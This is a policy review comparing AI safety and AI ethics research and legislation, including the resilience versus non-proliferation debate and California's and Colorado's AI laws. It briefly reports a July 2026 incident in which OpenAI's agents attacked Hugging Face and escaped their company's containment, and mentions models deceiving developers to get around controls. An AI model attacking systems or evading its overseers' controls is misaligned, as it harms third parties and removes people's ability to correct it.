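A second example comes closer to a conflict between the communities. Ghazi and colleagues proved in 2021 that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A robust model resists manipulated inputs, and a private model reveals little about the individuals in its training data. If a security agency demanded robustness and a data protection authority demanded privacy, a developer might need more data or have to accept worse results.

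Few people seem to be looking for such conflicts between the fields. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

They did not attempt such studies themselves, and they deliberately left out cases where the two fields' goals might be incompatible. They acknowledge that this may lead them to underestimate the value of confrontation where cooperation would weaken regulation. It also limits the conclusions anyone can draw about policy. Like the lists of common measures, the map can't show how many problems involve goals that are hard to reconcile, and some of the hardest disputes, such as how far to restrict access to powerful models, are over measures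 that one side wants and the other opposes.

### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers in two fields can study the same topics without working together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined collaboration directly in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) both. Roytburg and Miller linked the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers to their co-authors.

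One study of collaboration between AI safety and ethics researchers reports that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. But 2,328 people in the network, or 51%, had keywords from both fields and count as mixed, and the three percentages fit together exactly if collaborations with these people are left out. For every 100 collaborations between two safety specialists, the 73.5% figure implies 36 between a safety and an ethics specialist, and the 68.2% figure then implies 77 between two ethics specialists. That puts 177 of 213 collaborations, or 83.1%, within one field, without counting any that involve mixed researchers. Specialists do collaborate mostly within their own field, but the claim that four in five of all collaborations stay within one field is too strong.

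Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics specialists and found that 58% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from a general pattern in research, where a few prolific authors have many co-authors. The distances between specialists are better evidence that the fields are separate, though the gap is moderate. Only 16.9% of pairs with one specialist from each field were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

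Both studies found that researchers in the two fields share subjects but mostly work separately. The studies aren't fully independent, because both include papers from the same two ethics conferences. Their figures for papers that combine the fields differ, with 9.5% for Roytburg and Miller's mixed papers and 1.7% for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's bridging papers. A paper can count as mixed if it matches one keyword from each field's list, but it counts as bridging only if it discusses the other field's positions. Roytburg and Miller left out journals and preprints, and neither team covered the campaign briefs and draft bills in which people propose most policies.

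Roytburg and Miller say the split also appears in policy. They contrast the International AI Safety Report, which they think gives too little attention to bias, with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which they say does not address long-term catastrophic risk. Two documents are weak evidence for a pattern in global policy, and neither is a law.

Surveys and interviews can help explain why researchers in AI safety and ethics keep apart, which paper counts can't do. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects, such as interviews and experiments on how people react to chatbots. Most agreed that it produces valuable evidence, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated less often with other disciplines. Many respondents lacked time, money or access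 to participants. Some of the distance between the fields may therefore come from training and budgets rather than disagreement about which dangers matter. The study recruited mainly through a conference meant for both communities, so people who avoid the other field were probably underrepresented.

### Laws and bills sorted by risk

Laws are easier to compare with the two agendas than research papers, because a legislature has at least proposed an action. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 950 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards, by the risks they address. Some of the same researchers worked on CSET's comparison of five proposals. The categories came from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which groups risks into seven broad areas, including discrimination,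 misinformation, malicious use and failures of AI systems. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

The project has since grown into the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which covers more than 1,000 documents as of March 2026. The initiative lists the categories that appear in the most and fewest documents.

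| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Governance failure | Risks from interacting AI agents |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Devaluation of human work and culture |
| Loss of privacy | Centralization of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Neither agenda dominates the well-covered risks or the neglected ones. Among the well-covered risks, privacy is a present harm, while weak security can expose patients' records now or help someone attack critical infrastructure later. Among the neglected risks, the centralization of power is a harm that Bender, Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors accused the pause letter of ignoring, while interacting AI agents concern mainly safety researchers. Discrimination and dangerous capabilities, the clearest examples from each agenda, appear in neither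 column. Franklin, who scored far fewer texts, also found economic and societal risks among the least covered.

"Governance failure" probably ranks too high. In notes to an earlier version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model misunderstood the category and that nobody should rely on the category's ranking. Under the instructions that Hung and colleagues reproduce, a document counts only if it explains how governance might fail, because otherwise any bill that creates an agency could qualify. The model still tends to find coverage wherever a text uses the language of governance, and a systematic validation of its classifications is under way.

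The depth of coverage matters as much as its frequency. A document normally needs at least a paragraph of measures with clear procedures to get the top score in this scheme. A bill whose preamble mentions biased hiring, deepfakes and biological weapons gets the middle score on all three risks, even if it requires no action on them.

A long statute can get top scores on two risks without being synergistic, because it may bundle independent measures. For example, a defence budget act might contain one chapter on software that ranks job applicants and another on models that design pathogens.

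Real estate was among the three least covered sectors in the pilot. But AGORA usually leaves out general housing law, which may still protect a tenant rejected by a biased screening program.

Most documents in the map refer to "AI systems" or "AI models" in general, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that they put little emphasis on frontier systems. A general definition lets one law cover both a landlord's screening program and a frontier model, which is convenient for a coalition. It also leaves regulators to work out which duties make sense for a landlord and which for a frontier model developer.

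## Restricting access to AI or making society more resilient

People who worry about present harms and people who worry about catastrophic risk clash most directly over access to powerful AI. Governments could pursue non-proliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls on chips or bans on models that anyone can download. They could instead focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harmful uses or failures of AI, whoever built it.

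Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe the conflict between restricting access to AI and making society more resilient in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). (Arvind Narayanan is not the Narayanan who led CSET's comparison of five proposals.) Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually and remain under human control, as electricity and the internet did. If so, the most important dangers are entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, mass surveillance and concentrated power. Limiting access might help contain a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but it would worsen these dangers by leaving the market to a few companies. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely but might make available a system that nobody can control. They doubt that a compromise would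 work, and they advise governments to reject non-proliferation, the policy of limiting access to powerful AI.

### The argument against restricting access

Advocates of resilience argue first that restrictions on access are hard to enforce. Many organizations already share the code, data and training methods behind capable models, and a wealthy state can easily afford to train a leading one. Criminals will ignore a licence requirement. A government can monitor the data centres where companies train models, but as training gets cheaper, it has to monitor more and smaller data centres. Its restrictions then either fail or become more intrusive.

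A rule restricting access to AI could reduce competition even if it didn't stop criminals, because law-abiding companies would obey it. With fewer developers, more applications would depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would expose every application built on it. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also be less able to find flaws, because only researchers inside the approved companies would have the deep access that safety research requires.

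Restrictions can also fail suddenly, for example if someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. A government that had relied on keeping models scarce would then be unprepared. Narayanan and Kapoor add that central control encourages riskier designs. A developer that distrusts its users might let a chatbot read their search history to judge whether a request is malicious, which would give the AI more data and discretion.

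The claim about enforcement is weakest for chips. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. But *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reports that Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and only ASML supplies the most advanced machines for making them. Outsiders can also detect large training runs, because the data centres use so much power and some are visible from satellites. Controlling chips restricts access only as long as dangerous models need large numbers of them, and a shortage encourages developers to use fewer. LawAI suggests that the efficiency of the Chinese company DeepSeek may be an unintended result of US export controls.

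The claim about outside scrutiny is stronger, although a law could require approved companies to admit independent researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put defences where attacks happen. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but spam filters, browser protections and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also stop an attacker who learned the methods from a library.

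They sort resilience policies into four groups. They think that three of them would help however AI develops:

- protecting institutions such as the free press
- building up expertise and transparency
- specific defences such as early-warning systems

They concede that the remaining policies, which include open model releases and competition among regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

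### Why resilience could come too late

A society can learn from failures only if it survives them. The journalist Derek Thompson summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's view as being that technologies normally go through early safety chaos before regulators impose order, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. Those industries killed and injured many workers, but no single accident could kill millions of people. If one person could do that with the help of a newly released model, regulators would not get a second chance to write the rules. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

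LawAI's primer notes that prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible, and that nobody has a good defence against nuclear weapons, which leaves only treaties and deterrence. It still recommends strengthening defences against AI where possible, because restrictions are hard to enforce and tend to centralize power.

The AI Futures Project made the fuller case against Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become far more capable than people as a result. Defences that stop ordinary criminals would then fail. A company with good passwords is fairly safe from thieves, who can find easier victims, but not from a foreign intelligence service that wants its data in particular. Intelligence agencies therefore also check that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The AI Futures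 Project thinks that developers likewise have to ensure that a superhuman AI doesn't want to harm people. Giving defenders better AI wouldn't help if that AI also pursued its own goals.

The group also doubts that slow adoption will give society time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor found that organizations making important decisions about people, such as insurers and courts, still mostly use decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive users set the pace and cited a study in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. That figure is good evidence that people take up AI quickly, but weaker evidence that they hand over control, since a lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a draft still decides what to file.

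Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by a system with the wrong goals a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude with early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and others trusted that most alarms come to nothing. People who waited for certainty lost the time they needed to prepare. We know only in hindsight that this alarm was justified, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which was unfounded. But uncertainty about a danger is still a poor reason to ignore it.

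The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 offers some support to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that companies would notice an unreliable system in less critical settings before giving it access to anything important, but a leading company failed to contain its agents. However, the attack was not a catastrophe, and it led politicians to call for regulation, much as accidents with earlier technologies did.

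### The forecasts behind the choice

**Speed of progress.** Restricting access matters more if dangerous systems arrive before society has prepared. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote with the people behind *AI 2027*, compares the two groups' forecasts. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid transition to superintelligence. Three of its writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

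The right policy for cyberattacks could be wrong for pathogens, because the balance between attack and defence may differ. In computer security, defenders can examine their own systems before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free software tools have long found weaknesses on a scale no human could match, and that defenders benefited from adopting them. They acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. However, a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives defenders several chances to intervene.

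Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They agree that restricting access might help in the short run by giving defenders time. To restrict access for longer, governments would have to license releases, restrict open models and perhaps limit where researchers can work. The United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually reversed the policy, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

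People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still want the same policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on *LessWrong*, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because attackers will speed up and defenders can't safely slow down. That conclusion depends more on the balance between attack and defence than on the speed of progress.

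### What both camps accepted in 2025

The joint essay appeared in the magazine *Asterisk* on 12 November 2025. It came from a two-day workshop at CSET in July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find few. Kapoor and colleagues listed eleven points of agreement, about half of them on policy. The last two rows of the table come from the camps' own essays.

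| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* side |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits, and protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers | Support | Support |
| Government expertise to track AI | Support | Support |
| No AI control over critical systems | Support | Support, until developers can rigorously show that it is safe |
| Openness about rapid progress inside companies | Support | Support |
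| Research on making AI follow human intentions | Useful alongside other controls | Essential, because other controls will eventually fail |
| Limits on who may build powerful AI | Reject | Support limits on companies and treaties between countries |
| Open release of powerful models | Favour, with caution | Would not ban it while leaving companies alone |

The joint essay takes no position on licences, open models or limits on computing power. Most of the measures both camps support give governments information, which each camp wants for its own reasons, while the disputed measures restrict what people can do. This agreement is close to what Stix and Maas recommended, and it will probably last as long as nobody proposes a restriction. But it hasn't been enough to produce laws. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection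 for independent researchers. They had also planned to work with their opponents on measurements that would show which forecast was coming true.

Many laws fall outside this dispute. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone can oppose licences for the largest models and still support testing hiring software.

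### Design choices that pull against each other

Drafting a restriction requires trade-offs even when everyone agrees on the forecast. The table applies the seven design factors in LawAI's primer to a licence for training very large models (a form of non-proliferation) and to the screening of DNA orders (a form of resilience).

| Design factor | Licence for training | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
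| Prevent harm or respond to it | Prevents it, if officials can predict it | Prevents it at a late stage |
| Weaken attackers or strengthen defenders | Weakens attackers | Strengthens defenders |
| Concentration of power | Probably increases it | Hardly changes it |
| Precision | Blunt: also delays medical research | Narrow: covers one kind of attack |
| Enforcement | Easy while few companies can train such models | Harder, because suppliers must all take part |
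| Who can prevent the harm most cheaply | Perhaps the developer | The supplier |
| Whether regulation is the right tool | Hard to replace with anything voluntary | Public money or industry standards might also work |

The strongest conflict is between making rules easy to enforce and limiting the concentration of power. A regulator can monitor five companies more easily than five hundred, but five very large companies have more influence over the regulator.

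Guha and colleagues found similar conflicts between the goals of regulation. A government that fears catastrophe might restrict access to computing power, while one that fears monopoly might subsidize it. Efforts to win a technological race with other countries can also conflict with safeguards that slow development. Restrictions may also hide the problem they were meant to solve. People who tested whether chatbots could help with pathogens drew attention to weak laboratory safety and other gaps in biosecurity. Governments could close those gaps whatever happens to AI.

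Even people in the same camp can be unsure whether a policy would help or hurt. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh examined policies under four possible futures, ranging from an international agreement to slow AI down to an unrestrained race between companies. Some policies that looked good at first no longer did after this analysis.

Securing data centres against foreign spies would make it much harder to steal a model, but it would also hide progress from outsiders, so a company could make rapid advances in secret. Companies that no longer feared theft would also have more reason to race ahead. Export controls on AI chips would deny China computing power, but they encourage smuggling, which would make a later agreement harder to verify, and they push China to build its own chip industry. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree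 on whether these controls do more good than harm.

Marsh was more confident about a register of advanced chips and their owners, and about preparing equipment that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Both would make a later restriction easier without stopping anyone from training a model now.

### One licence, four labels

Suppose the imaginary country considers a law requiring any company to obtain a licence before it trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The company must protect the model against theft, assess its risks before training and keep a register of incidents. Researchers at OpenAI have suggested similar conditions, according to Guha and colleagues. They argue that a licence for release alone might come too late, because someone could steal a model its developer never meant to release.

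Such a law would be hard to run because a general-purpose model has no single use for officials to test, whereas a crash test can imitate real accidents. Officials would also have to decide which updates require a new licence. Licensing is possible for products with a narrow purpose, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024. But its median review of new drug applications took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, which would be a very long wait for an AI model. In a shorter brief, Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could also impede useful safety research.

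Such a law is hypothetical in the United States. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with federal evaluators and specified that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The licence changes the probability of catastrophe in two ways. It may delay the day when a dangerous model becomes available to everyone, and it may add risk by making society depend on a few models. Let q be the added probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, for each year in which everyone can obtain the model but defences aren't ready. Let d be the delay in years, and c the risk that concentration adds. Then, if defenders start work now and need longer than the delay to finish:

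ΔP = −(q × d) + c

All the numbers are invented, as before, and defenders need two years.

| Forecast | q | d | c | ΔP, points | ΔH, people per year | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders usually win, and rivals catch up in three months | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 | +0.02 | +300 | None, as both get worse |
| One release could kill millions, and rivals need a year | 0.40 | 1 | 0.03 | −0.37 | +300 | Conflicting |
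| One release could kill millions, but only a few companies could afford such training anyway | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | Independent |
| One release could kill millions, and the licence also curbs the largest companies | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | −0.40 | −200 | Synergistic |

The same law gets a different result under each forecast. The first row represents Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in which the licence reduces neither kind of harm. The last row represents the AI Futures Project's claim that limits on companies reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of catastrophe. People who agree about the danger of a single release can still disagree about the label, because they expect the law to affect the market differently.

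The law's wording can also change its label. If the legislature required licensed companies to admit outside researchers and exempted small developers from fees, the extra present harm might fall from 300 people to 40, which counts as zero. Under the forecast that one release could kill millions and rivals need a year, the law would change from conflicting to independent. Under the forecast that defenders usually win, it would still have no label, because the short delay would still reduce risk by less than concentration adds.

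The delay also has no benefit if defenders begin work only when the dangerous model becomes public, because the two unprotected years then start later but last just as long. The term q × d disappears, and even someone who fears a single release should expect the licence to raise the risk by 0.03 points. Restriction and resilience can therefore be complementary, though people sometimes present them as alternatives.

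A legislator who is unsure which forecast is right could weight each by how likely she thinks it is. If she gives a 10% chance to the forecast that one release could kill millions and rivals need a year to catch up, and 90% to the forecast that defenders usually win, the licence's expected ΔP is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.37, or about −0.02. The licence then reduces expected catastrophic risk, even though she thinks it will probably increase that risk. This holds as long as she gives the first forecast more than about a 5% chance.

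Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method. They share Loi and colleagues' doubts about such probabilities and add that experts' guesses can differ by a factor of ten or more. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the underlying assumptions are wrong, and the licence fails that test. They also think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project answers that laws against entrenched discrimination might fail the same standard, since people also dispute the beliefs behind them.

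The length of the delay is easier to measure than the danger, because officials could record how many months pass between the release of a leading model and the first freely available model with similar abilities. With a three-month delay and 0.03 points of added risk from concentration, the licence reduces catastrophic risk only if q is above 0.12. With a one-year delay, the threshold falls to 0.03, so the licence would reduce catastrophic risk even under the forecast that defenders usually win.

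## California's frontier AI laws and Colorado's discrimination law

In 2024 the California and Colorado legislatures passed bills that contained several measures from the shared lists. California's bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. Colorado's, which became law, targeted discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Both combined a duty of care with risk assessments, reports to the state and penalties. Neither took effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill and Colorado repealed its law before the starting date. The statutes that followed mostly require companies to disclose what they do.

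### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. No such model was known to exist in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave developers duties at three stages.

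1. Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write and follow a safety protocol, publishing a redacted copy.
2. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. After that, they had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

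Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it would have written the baseline argument from the Wikipedia test into law.

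The bill's audits, incident reports, disclosures and liability provisions are all on the shared lists. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeated violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability for violations to its customers. This is close to the ban on disclaimers on the Center for AI Safety's list, and the center's political arm co-sponsored the bill.

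The bill's whistleblower protections were broader than its other provisions. They covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and applied even to warnings about models too small to be subject to the other duties.

Cloud companies would have had to keep records of their customer checks for seven years. The final text reduced the conflict with privacy a little by letting them ask a corporate customer for business contact details instead of information that identified a particular person.

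### Who supported SB 1047, and why

In April 2024, SB 1047 had three sponsors and 38 other supporting organizations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Most were AI safety groups, start-ups and investors, and only one was a union body, representing the state's iron workers. Nine business associations opposed the bill. Neither the support list nor the opposition list includes DAIR, AI Now, Data & Society or an established civil rights organization.

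The bill's sponsors supported it for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cited researchers' warnings about extinction, while Encode Justice stressed testing and security. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power, wrote about concentration, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could favour some customers over others. The April version of the bill therefore required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and banned discriminatory ones. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also raised concentration but opposed the bill, arguing that the rules would protect the largest developers from new competitors.

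The final text dropped the pricing rule but kept CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups an alternative to the large companies. Economic Security California Action remained a sponsor, and its director criticized the veto in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Stix and Maas warned that agreements without shared reasons break easily, but this one survived the loss of the pricing rule, which mattered to one partner, perhaps because CalCompute served the same purpose.

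That September, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, joining the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation (*Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom*, 2024). The National Organization for Women sent a similar letter, according to its *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. More than 120 actors, writers and producers signed another, warning that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

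In supporting SB 1047, SAG-AFTRA wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and cited harm its members had already suffered. The bill did not address that harm, although the union's support looks like the agreement Stix and Maas hoped for. A studio that copied a performer's face without consent would not have caused a "critical harm" under the bill, and Newsom had just signed two separate bills on digital replicas. The union may have expected that a state able to discipline AI companies over catastrophes would later discipline them over other things. That is a reason to support regulation in general, but it doesn't make SB 1047 synergistic.

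Some organizations asked for measures of both kinds. In a letter that month, a group of them urged Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to publish documentation about their training data. He signed AB 2013.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said businesses might leave California, and that Representative Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from the state urged a veto.

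### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a single state might have to regulate alone. He objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover.

Newsom wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He added that it would impose strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He thought a law should consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also wanted rules to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

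Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks". This resembles Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinction between well-understood and speculative problems. But his preferred test, based on how people use a system, is much better for finding biased decisions than for finding a dangerous model still in the laboratory. A model that can help design a pathogen can be dangerous even if no hospital or lender uses it.

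### What remained in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of experts for recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on its report. Wiener's office described the bill as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill much narrower than its predecessor. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, but the state doesn't prescribe what the framework should achieve. Catastrophic risk now means the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

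SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations from the bill Newsom vetoed and added one based on revenue, so its main duties depend even more on size. Newsom apparently accepted a size threshold once the duties were lighter. SB 53 does not require developers to prepare for a full shutdown or cloud providers to check their customers, and it does not ban the release of unreasonably risky models.

Legislators also gave up outside audits, which had overwhelming support among the surveyed experts and the public. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped that requirement in response to opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

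SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 would have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently without hurting anyone. Under SB 53, an event like that is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. SB 1047 would have covered any behaviour that no user had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

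The coalition behind SB 53 differed less from SB 1047's than the text of the two bills did. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. Civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported SB 53, and so did Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations that had opposed SB 1047 outright took the softer position of opposing SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. Opposition fell as the duties shrank, but two bills are too few to tell how much of the fall was due to the lighter duties and how much to a year of public debate.

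Other states have since followed California, including New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on frontier developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that California's SB 813 became law in 2026. Its author had introduced it in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems, an idea similar to the audits dropped from SB 53.

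### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205 became law on 17 May 2024. Lawyers at Inside Global Tech expected it and California's SB 1047 to serve as de facto national standards because Congress had not acted.

The Colorado law applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that are a substantial factor in a consequential decision about matters such as education, employment, lending or health care. It covered systems of any size, including a small program that ranked job applicants, but not a frontier model that played no part in such decisions. Developers and deployers (the businesses that used these systems) had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and notify people when AI helped make a decision about them.

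A company that found discrimination had 90 days to report it to the Attorney General. It had a defence if it followed a recognized risk-management framework and found and fixed the problem itself, for example through red teaming. Tokson and colleagues had recommended red teaming for both agendas, and in Colorado it would have helped companies find bias.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Industry critics called the law unworkable and said it would burden small companies most. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 but repeatedly failed to agree on changes. Polis convened a working group in autumn 2025.

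In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI discrimination law. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* reports that the federal government moved to join the suit, its first such move against a state AI law, as part of its campaign to override state rules. Musk had, however, supported SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk.

Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the reports to the Attorney General, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when software materially influences a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against a person, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the software's role in it. The person can correct inaccurate data and,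 as far as is commercially reasonable, have the decision reviewed by someone with the authority to overrule the software. Such a review may help a rejected applicant more than an impact assessment that she never sees, but the new law doesn't require anyone to look for patterns of discrimination across thousands of applicants.

The start date was the end of October 2026, but enforcement was uncertain. At the parties' joint request, a federal court had barred the Attorney General from beginning enforcement for a set period. He was still writing the detailed rules, and business groups were pressing him to reconsider them and allow more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

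| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | To prevent critical harm | None | To prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Assessment | Developer's tests and a yearly outside audit | Published summary of the developer's own assessments | Deployer's yearly impact assessment | None |
| Reports to the state | Incidents, within 72 hours | Incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Discrimination, within 90 days | None |
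| Limit on shifting liability by contract | For violations of the bill | None | None known | For a company's own discrimination |

Legislators in both states first passed bills imposing a duty of reasonable care. Both governors had doubts and each convened a working group, and the later statutes relied mainly on disclosure. This pattern supports Arnold and Toner's claim that the two camps face the same opponents, although it doesn't show that a joint campaign would have done better.

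### Why the two agendas got separate laws

California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0, so the imaginary legislature in which 30 members worry about present harms and 25 about catastrophe is a poor model of the state. Supporters needed a governor's signature and fewer powerful opponents more than they needed extra votes.

Wiener defended SB 1047 as a narrow bill, saying it affected only a handful of developers and created "zero new duties" for companies building applications. Covering hiring software as well would have given every large employer in California a reason to oppose it. Colorado's drafters also narrowed their law in 2026, excluding general-purpose language models if nobody configures or markets them for consequential decisions and the developer's terms forbid such use.

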